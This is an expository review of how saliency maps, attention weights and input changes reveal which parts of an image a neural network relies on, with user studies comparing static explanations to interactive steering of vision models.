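# Steering where a neural network looks: interactive control compared with saliency maps

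## What saliency maps show and what steering would change

An image classifier is a neural network that uses the pixels of a picture to compute a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "boat" or "horse", and outputs the class with the highest score. The calculation uses millions of learned numbers, called parameters, and the output doesn't show which part of the picture mattered. Researchers usually try to find this out with a saliency map, also called a heatmap or an attribution map. It is a picture that scores each part of the input by its apparent importance to the model's output, often in colours from blue to red.

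People are interested in these maps partly because classifiers can reach right answers from the wrong evidence. *Efficient Human-in-the-loop System for Guiding DNNs Attention* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives several examples. A network trained on photographs from COCO, a large public collection in which the boats are on rivers or the sea, recognised boats from waves, coastlines and the border between hull and water. Another network detected lipstick partly from the eyes and eyebrows, because people who wear lipstick in the training portraits tend to wear other make-up too. Such cues are called shortcuts because they predict the label in the training data but are not what the task is about.

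A map may reveal a shortcut to a person who studies it, but the network keeps using the water. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, call such an explanation static because the user sees it once and cannot act on it. With steering, a person deliberately changes which parts of the input a model uses. Experiments are needed to test whether such changes work as intended and whether they help people more than a map does.

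### Computing a saliency map

Input gradients give the simplest map. The gradient of a score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, whose class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear model approximates it for images very close to a given one, and the weights of that approximation are the gradients. To make the map, one runs the image through the network, picks a class, and computes the gradient of its score at every pixel in a single backward pass. Each pixel's value in the map is the largest absolute gradient among its three colour channels.

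The result is detailed, but it depends little on the class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, point out that for a photograph with a cat and a dog in it, pixel-level gradient maps for "cat" and for "dog" look nearly identical. Their own method works further inside the network, at the last convolutional layer. Such a layer slides small learned filters across its input and produces one grid of numbers per filter, a feature map, with high values wherever that filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM first computes a weight for each feature map k:

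αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the score of the chosen class, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. So αₖ is an average gradient: it estimates how much the class score would rise if the pattern were stronger everywhere. The method then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative totals to zero:

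map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative cells because these probably belong to other classes. Because Grad-CAM works so deep in the network, its map has low resolution. For VGG, a standard network of the time, the map has only 14 × 14 cells, which software then stretches over the whole image. Grad-CAM can show that the cat and not the dog raised the score for "tiger cat", but not whether the stripes or the ears raised it.

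Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map responded to the lettering, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

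Occlusion is slow because it requires a new run of the network for every position of the square. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, mention that some variants take hours for a single image. They also show that the map depends on the size of the square. In their example, only large squares emphasized the main subject. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM produced a map very similar to occlusion's on their cat-and-dog photograph, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

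Ancona and colleagues also warn against judging maps by eye, since people favour maps that match their expectations. Fidelity, or faithfulness, is easily confused with plausibility. Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what the model relies on, while plausibility is how well it matches what people think the model should use. A map that highlights the boat is plausible, but it has poor fidelity if the network used the water. Experimenters have since tested popular methods for this fault.

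### Attention weights

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, contain numbers that look like a ready-made saliency map. So do vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (pieces of words, or patches of an image) and represents each one as a list of numbers, a vector. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who introduced the design, let each token collect information from the others in proportion to how well they match. The collecting token has a query vector q. Every token i it can draw on has a key vector kᵢ, for matching, and a value vector vᵢ, which holds the information to pass on. With d the length of the query and key vectors, the calculation is:

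sᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

output = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ

The middle line is the softmax function. It turns the matching scores s into attention weights w, which are never negative and sum to one. Suppose three regions of an image score 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Suppose a person wants the model to draw on the last region and adds 3 to its score. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) note in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* that adding a constant c to a score multiplies that item's exponential by eᶜ, which here is about 20. The scores become 2, 1 and 3, and the weights become 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The last region now has the largest weight, and the other two have lost most of theirs, though the ratio between them is unchanged. Because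 the weights sum to 1, raising one lowers the rest. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out that, for the same reason, a model cannot lower all its weights at once when nothing in the input deserves attention. Setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight exactly zero. Vaswani and colleagues used this to stop a position from drawing on later ones, and it works just as well for excluding part of an image.

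A transformer performs this calculation many times in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with its own attention weights. The original design had eight heads in each layer. Qwen3-VL-8B, the vision-language model that *Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026) studies most closely, has 1,152 heads in total in its language part. It therefore computes 1,152 sets of weights over the image for every word it produces, and these sets can differ.

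### Attention, saliency and reliance

"Where the model looks" can refer to the attention weights, to the scores in a saliency map, or to reliance. Reliance is causal: a model relies on a region if changing that region changes its output. An invented classifier shows how far the three can diverge. Its score for "boat" is

score = 1 × object + 3 × background

where "object" measures how strongly the shape of a boat appears and "background" how much water there is. The classifier answers "boat" when the score exceeds 2. Suppose also that the two coefficients come from an attention head with weight 0.8 on the object and 0.2 on the background, and that the values behind those weights have sizes 1.25 and 15. The products are 1 and 3, as required.

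One photograph shows a small boat on the open sea (object 1, background 1, score 4), and another shows a boat that nearly fills the frame (object 3, background 0.5, score 4.5).

| Measure | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, both photographs | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Gradient, both photographs | 1 | 3 |
| Score lost on removal, open sea | 1 | 3 |
| Score lost on removal, close-up | 3 | 1.5 |

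The attention weights highlight the boat in both photographs, and the gradients highlight the water. Removing each part in turn shows that the label "boat" depends on the water in the open-sea photograph and on the boat in the close-up. Without its water, the open-sea photograph scores 1 and loses the label; without its boat, it scores 3 and is still labelled "boat", although only empty sea remains. The close-up scores 3 and keeps the label without its water, but scores 1.5 and loses the label without its boat.

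Ancona and colleagues use two investments to illustrate the difference between gradient and contribution. If final capital is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, an extra dollar adds more to the total when it goes into the second. But if someone put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, 105,000 dollars of the total came from the first and only 10,000 from the second. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change in an investment, while removing the investment shows how much it contributed to the total.

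Attention weights can mislead, as in the toy example, because each weight multiplies a value vector. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) argues that analyzing the weights alone leaves out the size of that vector. The effect is large in real models. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that vision-language models put high attention weights on the same few image tokens, mostly in the background, whichever word they were processing. Blocking attention to those tokens barely changed performance, while blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it significantly.

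A model can also attend strongly to the right place and still answer wrongly. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) asked models to read text in photographs and compared attention inside the box that held the answer with attention in other boxes of the same size. The correct box received more attention in most layers, by about the same margin whether the model answered rightly or wrongly. Attention can miss parts of the mechanism, too. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a follow-up to Gandikota and Bau's work, attention to the described region identified the heads that read that region, but few of those that pass the information on and none of those that determine the language of the answer.

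Measuring how much a model relies on part of an image requires changing the input. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), researchers swapped the backgrounds of photographs and compared accuracy on backgrounds from the object's own class with accuracy on random ones. The drop measures dependence on background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) ran a finer version on 35 vision models, including recent vision-language models. Placing objects on plain or noisy backgrounds lowered accuracy by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. When the object was erased and the hole filled in, six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among a thousand classes. Accuracy fell by a further 9 to 19 points between the most and least related background scenes. These experiments show, without saliency maps, that the models rely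 mainly on the object but also appreciably on its surroundings.

Such tests also have a weakness, because their results depend on how much of the image one changes at once. Ancona and colleagues describe an image of a handwritten digit in which deleting many pixels together from a uniform area lowers the score, even though deleting any one of them may have little effect. Anyone who claims that a network relies on part of an image therefore needs to specify the region changed and what replaced it.

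### Three places to steer

A person can intervene on the input, on the internal weighting while the model runs, or on training.

A user can steer at the input by cropping, covering or marking the picture, without changing the network. Zhang and colleagues gave models an enlarged crop around the correct answer alongside the full image. On questions where the answer filled less than half a percent of the picture, accuracy rose from 39% to 70% for LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, and from 66% to 76% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The crops came from the dataset's own answer boxes, so these figures show the gain for a user who knows exactly where to look. A poor crop can make a model's answer worse. *LookWise* (2026) reports a model that answered correctly from the whole image, but when given a crop with a prominent "SLOW DOWN" sign, it answered with the words on the sign.

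Run-time steering, such as adding 3 to a region's attention score as above, changes one decision of a trained model without changing its learned parameters. Gandikota and Bau similarly push attention in 100 selected heads onto one panel of a comic strip and off the others. The user controls the strength of the push, but Guardieiro and colleagues show that in language models, boosting one part of a prompt too much can suppress other parts needed for the answer.

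Training-time steering changes the network's parameters. In explanation-guided learning, people mark which parts of the training images the network should use, and training penalises the network for departing from the marks. He et al. reduced the marking to mouse clicks, with a left click for a region the network should use and a right click for one it should not. Their system compares the clicks with the network's Grad-CAM map, adds the difference to the error that training minimises, and fine-tunes the network in rounds until the user is satisfied.

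The toy classifier shows why it matters where the change is made. For the boat on the open sea, covering the water lowers the score from 4 to 1, while moving all the attention weight to the boat gives 1.25. Both changes remove the background's influence, but the classifier then stops answering "boat" because it never learned to rely much on the boat itself. Retraining could change the coefficients to, say, 3 and 0, which would give a score of 3 and a correct answer based on the boat. But retraining also affects how the classifier scores every later photograph, including kinds that nobody marked.

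### Three tests of success

The easiest test is whether the model's output follows the user's choice. Gandikota and Bau's steered model described the chosen comic panel in 83.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. A result like this shows that the control works, but not that using it is a good idea, since a model that follows every instruction will also follow a user who points at the wrong region.

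It is harder to show that a steered model relies on the right evidence. A tidier saliency map is weak support, particularly when training used the same kind of map as its target. Changing the input again is a stronger test. If a retrained boat classifier has stopped using water, its answers should stay the same when the background changes. Steering inside the network needs the same check, because background information may still reach the output through attention heads that nobody adjusted.

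The last test is human-AI team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right when a person decides with a model's help. A fair test compares people who can steer the model with people who see a static explanation from it. A method can pass the other tests and still fail this one, because the user has to know which region matters, notice when the model has it wrong, and draw the right conclusion from whether the answer changes. When Nguyen and colleagues let users choose the image patches a bird classifier used, they found no statistically significant gain in accuracy over static explanations.

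## Tests of saliency maps: are they faithful, and do they help people?

If people do better by steering a model than by looking at a saliency map, the importance of that result depends on how good the map was. A map's faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody knows what the correct map for a real network looks like, so researchers have relied on indirect tests. To measure usefulness, they have given maps to people making decisions and counted the correct decisions.

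### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a saliency map depends on the network at all. They computed a trained classifier's map for a picture, replaced the learned parameters in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and computed the map again. They then randomized the lower layers one at a time until no learned parameters remained, measuring how similar each new map was to the original. If the map stays the same throughout, it does not depend on what the network learned.

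In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a boat might be labelled "horse", and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures. If its maps resemble those of a network trained on the true labels, the maps cannot explain the relationship between pictures and labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each step of the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed when the network's parameters were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together, failed for the same reason. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. It averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two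 images. After several blocks of layers were randomized, a person could still see the bird in the map, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer correlated with the original. The multiplication explains why the bird stayed visible, since a picture of a bird multiplied by random numbers still looks like a bird. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image and uses no trained network, produced images strikingly similar to some of the maps.

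Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the result depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. If an untrained network already represents the strokes reasonably well, its map and the trained network's map may both correctly highlight the digit. Photographs with one centred object could have the same problem. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks for which they knew the correct map in advance. In one, the network had to decide whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the check on this second task, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one.

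The two findings are compatible. Yona and Greenfeld showed, with example maps rather than similarity scores, that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. But on an ordinary photograph of a bird, it gives almost the same map for a trained network as for an untrained one, so it is a poor tool for finding faults in the network with such images. They also suggest that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, and the boat classifier of the previous section supports this. Its gradient map changes whenever its coefficients change, so it would pass the test. Yet in the close-up, the map ranks the water above the boat, even though removing the boat lowers the classifier's score more than removing the water does.

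Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to the maps of a redesigned image transformer and reported that randomising the parameters changed the maps greatly.

### The dispute over attention weights

The network does at least use attention weights in its calculation. In a well-known dispute, language-processing researchers disagreed about whether this makes the weights an explanation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied recurrent networks with one layer of attention on top. Recurrent networks read a text word by word and keep a running summary. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

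Neither expectation held consistently. On film reviews, attention weights had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with the effect of deleting each word, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones. The researchers also tested alternative weights, both by shuffling the original ones at random and by searching for weights as different as possible that left the output almost unchanged. In one negative review, the network put much of its attention on "waste". Moving the attention to "was" gave the same prediction, and random shuffling changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Changing the weights did change the answer in some cases, such as when a network had recognised diabetes from a patient's hospital notes, probably because a few words were decisive.

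Jain and Wallace suspect the recurrent design is responsible. Each position's vector can contain information from every other word, so the weight at "waste" is not a weight on that word alone. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the argument from alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights using parameters it learned together with the rest of its parameters. Weights that an experimenter picks separately for each text do not come from a trained model. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding an alternative does not make the original false.

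They proposed other tests, scored by F1, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Setting all the attention weights to the same value barely lowered the score on two news datasets (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them). Attention did almost nothing on these datasets, so they could not settle the question. Next they gave the attention weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.863 with equal weights and 0.905 with the original network's weights, which suggests that the original weights had captured some information about which words matter.

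Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. This worked for several datasets, though the weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace found. On film reviews, a second network matched the original's score with clearly different weights, but when Wiegreffe and Pinter gave such weights to the simple network, its score on the reviews fell to 0.700. They conclude that attention can provide a plausible explanation, but that their results should make people cautious about treating it as the one faithful account of a prediction.

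In later work, the answer depends more on the model and the task. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reported that misleading alternatives were harder to find when networks were also trained to predict hidden words. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), researchers tested question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another, and training a second network failed to produce different attention weights on either task.

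The shuffling experiment was also a crude form of run-time steering. Where shuffling left the prediction unchanged, a user who changed the attention weights by hand would probably have had little effect either. The experiment used small recurrent networks with a single attention layer, so transformers need to be tested separately.

### A mathematical limit

The tests so far apply to particular methods and networks, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit for a whole family of methods in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The family includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which estimates each feature's contribution by averaging over many combinations of the other features. Both methods compare the input x with a baseline, such as a black image or the training data, and both have two properties that people often cite in their favour.

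A method is complete if its scores φ add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the same score it would get if its function were the whole model.

Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes a little, for example whether it rises or falls. Call "it rises" the first hypothesis and "it falls" the second. Specificity is the probability, for the least favourable model, that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity is the same worst-case probability of choosing the second hypothesis when that one is true. For any rule that uses only the scores of a complete and linear method, Bilodeau and colleagues proved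 that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss, with 0.5 for both, already reaches this limit.

The proof makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the small range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line segments outside it. Large enough networks of ReLUs, the common units that turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged, satisfy the second assumption.

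A model with a single feature shows why the result holds. If the input is 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness fixes the feature's score at f(1) − f(0). Consider three models that all output 1 at both points. Near the input, the first model's output rises with the feature, the second's falls and the third's stays constant. All three get a score of 0, even though this difference is what the user cares about. The score depends on the output at a distant baseline, and a flexible model's output can change direction between the input and that baseline.

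This theorem describes the worst case, and real networks might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, which the theorem does not cover, are reliable for small enough changes and sometimes did much better on simple tables of data. On the three image datasets, all the methods were close to guessing. But those tests asked about individual pixels, and people usually look for larger regions in a heatmap, so the tests were harder than ordinary use.

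Their alternative is to change the input repeatedly and record the output. For ten features of a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence more than 90% of the time without false alarms. This takes a lot of computation, but it directly measures the model's reliance on its features.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models, and put every feature in order. The proof-checking program Lean has verified the central argument. For example, if boats almost always appear with water, one network may rely more on the boat and an equally accurate one more on the water. A single ranking for both networks must then be wrong about one of them or leave the order of boat and water open.

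### Removing the expected evidence from medical images

Medical images allow a direct test of which parts of an image a network relies on, because doctors know where the evidence for many diseases should be. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on about 93,000 chest X-rays to detect five conditions. They trained separate networks on full images, on images with the lungs removed and on images showing only the lungs. The masks followed either the exact outline of the lungs or a rectangle around them.

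Performance here is measured by AUC, the probability that a network gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it. Chance is 0.5. Networks trained on images with the whole rectangle removed still reached at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.60. For every condition, networks trained on full images did better on X-rays without lungs than on X-rays with only lungs.

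Some of this evidence is legitimate, since an enlarged heart is visible outside the lung outline and fluid around the lungs may be too. To find out how much a doctor could still see, Sourget and colleagues showed 75 images with different masks to a radiology resident with five years of experience. The images without lungs included 35 cases of the conditions, and the resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible. This was a single reader, who also found some complete X-rays difficult without more information about the patient. Still, the networks were evidently using information that a trained reader could not recognise as a sign of disease.

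The first result from photographs of the back of the eye was more reassuring. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and in particular from the size of the "cup" within it relative to the disc. Networks trained and tested on the disc alone reached an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.58 for networks that saw everything except the disc. But the disc-only network was highly sensitive to the size of the visible area, even though disc size is not in itself a sign of glaucoma. When the researchers enlarged that area in only one group of patients, the AUC reached 1.0 at the smallest enlargement.

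A saliency map cannot expose this kind of fault, because it marks a region without showing which property of it the network uses. SHAP highlighted the optic disc, which looks correct. Steering the network towards the disc would not help, since it already looks there. SHAP was more informative about heart enlargement, where it highlighted pacemakers, a shortcut any doctor would recognise. On X-rays without lungs, it highlighted areas at the edge of the image for no apparent reason.

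### Heatmaps compared with similar examples

A saliency map that is not fully faithful might still help people decide. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 lay users and 11 machine-learning experts. Each user saw a photograph, the label a classifier had chosen and the classifier's confidence, and had to say whether the label was right. Some users saw nothing else, while others also saw a heatmap or the photograph's three nearest neighbours (the most similar training images from the class the classifier had chosen).

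The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the classifier's confidence, or from a program that outlines the most prominent object without using the classifier. Maps from that program therefore contain no information about the classifier's decision. The photographs came from ImageNet, which has 1,000 everyday and natural classes, or from a harder set of 120 dog breeds. A third of the selected images had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered their pixels very slightly to make the classifier fail.

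| Help in addition to the label and confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, users did significantly better with the similar images than with Grad-CAM or the prominent-object map. The three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly. On dogs, users did significantly worse with either Extremal Perturbation or the similar images than with no explanation.

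These averages come from a mixture in which two-thirds of the labels were wrong, far more than in normal use. Nguyen and colleagues therefore reweighted the results for unaltered photographs to match how often each kind of case occurs. This improved the results for heatmaps on ImageNet. Accuracy was 80.8% when labels were accepted automatically above a fixed confidence level, 84.8% for people with only the confidence score, and up to 88.8% for people with a heatmap. The prominent-object map also showed this improvement, so at least some of it cannot have come from learning where the classifier looked. On dogs, the automatic rule scored 81.1%. People with heatmaps did worse than that, while people with similar images scored 82.9%.

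The same contrast between familiar and unfamiliar subjects appeared with adversarial photographs. On ImageNet, similar images gave the best result, 75.1%, about four points above the confidence score alone. With adversarial dogs, the confidence score alone worked best, and adding any explanation tended to make users accept the wrong breed. Lay users could not tell closely related breeds apart, and a heatmap covering the dog's body did not show which feature distinguished them.

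Like lay users on ImageNet, the experts did better with similar images than with Grad-CAM. The six who saw similar images averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%. The groups were small, so this only suggests that expertise does not make up for the heatmap's disadvantage.

The study also undermines a common way of choosing between maps, which is to score each heatmap by how well it overlaps with a box that people have drawn around the object. These scores correlated at most weakly with user accuracy (0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet), and there was almost no correlation in the other comparisons. The scores measure plausibility, and a heatmap may cover the object just as well when the model's label is wrong.

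### Why a sensible-looking map misleads

In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) showed users a picture and a question about it, and asked them to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Users were right 57.18% of the time without explanations and 56.87% of the time with maps of the model's attention.

Ray and colleagues scored each map's relevance by comparing it with records of where people look when they answer the same questions. Users expected a correct answer when the map highlighted relevant areas, but relevance was almost identical for right and wrong answers, at 0.32 and 0.31. In one example, the model was asked what kind of truck was in a picture. It attended to the truck but answered "pickup" when it was a dump truck.

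A saliency map is weak evidence that an answer is right if it looks sensible almost as often when the model is wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model is right 70% of the time, and its map looks sensible for 80% of right answers and 78% of wrong ones. Seeing a sensible map should then raise the user's estimate that the answer is right only from 70% to about 70.5%, so a user who takes the map as strong evidence will trust the model too much.

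Training a map to imitate human attention does not solve this. When Ray and colleagues did so, the map's relevance rose to 0.57 for right answers, but also to 0.54 for wrong ones. They had more success with "error maps", which they made by training a second network to predict when the model would fail and using Grad-CAM to highlight the regions behind that prediction. Together with improved attention maps, error maps raised users' accuracy to about 60%. In one version, users recognised 60% of the model's failures, up from 49%, but their accuracy on its correct answers fell from 64% to 60%, so part of the gain came from users being more suspicious of the model. In the other version, accuracy rose on both right and wrong answers. Because every group that saw error maps also saw the improved attention maps, the study cannot separate their effects.

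Both user studies used old models. The image classifier was right on 73% of ImageNet photographs, and the question-answering model chose from a fixed list of 3,129 answers. The studies' percentages therefore can't be assumed to hold for current systems, but Zhang and colleagues' 2025 experiments showed that the underlying problem persists in newer vision-language models.

### Where maps have helped

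The evidence that saliency maps help people is stronger outside image classification. Nguyen and colleagues list earlier studies in which highlighting the important parts of the input helped people sort books into categories, judge the sentiment of film reviews, detect fake reviews and predict from medical records whether a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. In another study, highlighted words improved people's performance in question answering. This may be because people can read and judge a highlighted word or a named measurement at once, whereas a highlighted patch on a dog doesn't show which feature mattered. But when the task involved house prices, such explanations had little value and sometimes made people's performance worse.

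For images, saliency maps seem most useful when a person is searching for faults in a model and the fault involves a visible object in an unexpected place, like the pacemakers in the X-rays. One clear example can be enough to justify masking the object to test whether the network depends on it. The map doesn't have to be as reliable for this use as it does for a decision about a single patient or photograph.

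Explanations can raise average accuracy without making people better at noticing the model's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations of text classifiers raised team accuracy because they made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was right. If the model is usually right, accepting more of its answers raises the average. The same can happen in experiments on steering, so they need to report accuracy separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong.

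## Model experiments: redirecting vision models while they run

Steering can help people only if the region they choose governs the model's output. Researchers have tried to achieve this by changing the picture, by building models that take a region as an extra input, and by changing the attention weights of a trained model. None of these methods requires retraining for each picture or choice of region.

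### Cropping, covering and drawing on the picture

Much of the early work used CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into vectors and places matching ones close together. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's vector with the vectors of the class names and picks the nearest. The picture's vector describes the whole picture, so a user who cares about one object needs a way to single it out.

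The simplest ways to direct a vision model to part of an image are to crop the image or cover the rest, but Sun, Fang and colleagues argue in *Alpha-CLIP* (2023) that both remove context the model may need. Drawing a mark on the image leaves the surroundings in place. *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023) reports that a red circle makes CLIP respond to the region inside it. To locate an object from a caption, the researchers drew several marks over the picture and had CLIP choose the one that fitted the caption. Circles worked better than boxes, arrows and the other marks tested. The marks could also trigger problematic biases in the model.

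Sun and colleagues compared such methods on photographs from 919 ImageNet classes, using the true outline of each object. CLIP alone classified 73.5% correctly. A version given the object on a plain background classified 63.5% correctly, despite further training on such pictures. With a red circle, CLIP scored 73.4%, so the circle made almost no difference to naming the main object. It did help with finding objects. On RefCOCO, a collection of phrases that each refer to one object in a picture, the circle method found the right object 49.8% of the time, compared with 45.8% for a method based on cropping.

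Cropping can also make newer vision-language models less accurate. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested models on pictures containing an unexpected object, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. Cropping the picture to that object lowered the share of answers that matched the picture on eight of nine open models, by 2 to 13 percentage points. It corrected some wrong answers but made more right ones wrong. Sharpening the object or raising its contrast did not help any of the nine models.

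The result was different when the picture had lost detail. After Vankadaru and DuTell blurred whole pictures, restoring only the unexpected object raised the share of picture-based answers by 10 to 35 percentage points on all nine models. This fits with Zhang and colleagues, who found that models read tiny details better when given an enlarged crop alongside the full picture. Without the crop, the models had seen too little of the detail.

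Models do much worse when the crop is in the wrong place. Vankadaru and DuTell also tested three recent commercial models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon). The models gave the answer shown in the picture in 83% to 91% of cases when given only a crop of the unexpected object, and in 30% to 51% when given a random crop of the same size.

### Models that accept a region, a phrase or a gaze

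Sun and colleagues built Alpha-CLIP to mark a region of a picture without altering the picture itself. A colour image has three channels, for red, green and blue. Alpha-CLIP takes a fourth, in which 1 marks the chosen region and 0 the rest. The weights that process this channel start at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly like CLIP. The researchers then trained it on millions of pairs of regions and descriptions, which they generated automatically. In a tenth of the training samples they marked the whole picture, so that the model could still describe complete scenes.

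On the same 919 classes, Alpha-CLIP scored 73.4% with no region marked, 75.6% with a box around the object and 77.4% with its exact outline. The regions came from the dataset's own labels of the object to be named, so a user would have to pick out that object to get the same improvement. The extra training was not essential for this task, because an adapted version of MaskCLIP, which masks attention inside the unchanged network, reached 77.0%. Alpha-CLIP's advantage is that it can replace CLIP inside larger systems that need a description of every part of the picture and not just one summary vector.

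Instead of drawing a region, a user can name what matters. Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, added this ability to DINOv2, a vision network that learned from pictures alone and tends to represent the most prominent object. Their version, SteerViT, leaves the original parameters fixed and inserts small layers in which each patch of the picture collects information from the user's phrase. A gate controls how much of it enters:

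new patch vector = old patch vector + tanh(α) × information from the phrase

The number α starts at zero, and tanh(0) = 0, so training starts from the original network. SteerViT then learns to mark the patches that a phrase refers to. It adds 21 million parameters, whereas vision-language models train a billion or more.

To test SteerViT, Ruthardt and colleagues used an image editor to insert small objects into photographs of six kinds of scene, such as a fruit bowl in a kitchen. Given one kitchen with a fruit bowl, a network had to find another among several hundred kitchens, a fifth of which contained one. DINOv2 succeeded 44% of the time, because it represented all the kitchens similarly. SteerViT, given a phrase describing the object, succeeded 96% of the time. Its accuracy fell by 48 percentage points when the phrase described the wrong object. That drop is good evidence that the phrase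 controls the result, and it also shows how much accuracy a user could lose by giving the wrong phrase.

A phrase's effect depends on the stage at which it enters the model. Adding the phrase's vector to CLIP's finished picture vector improved retrieval by only 0.02%. But FLAIR, an earlier model that uses the phrase to decide how to combine finished patch vectors, reached 81%, so a phrase can have a large effect even after the network has processed the picture. Ruthardt and colleagues also measured attention on mosaics of four photographs, and found that its agreement with the outline of the named object rose from 14.3% to 50.2% on a measure that combines precision and completeness. The retrieval test is stronger evidence because attention can move without changing the output.

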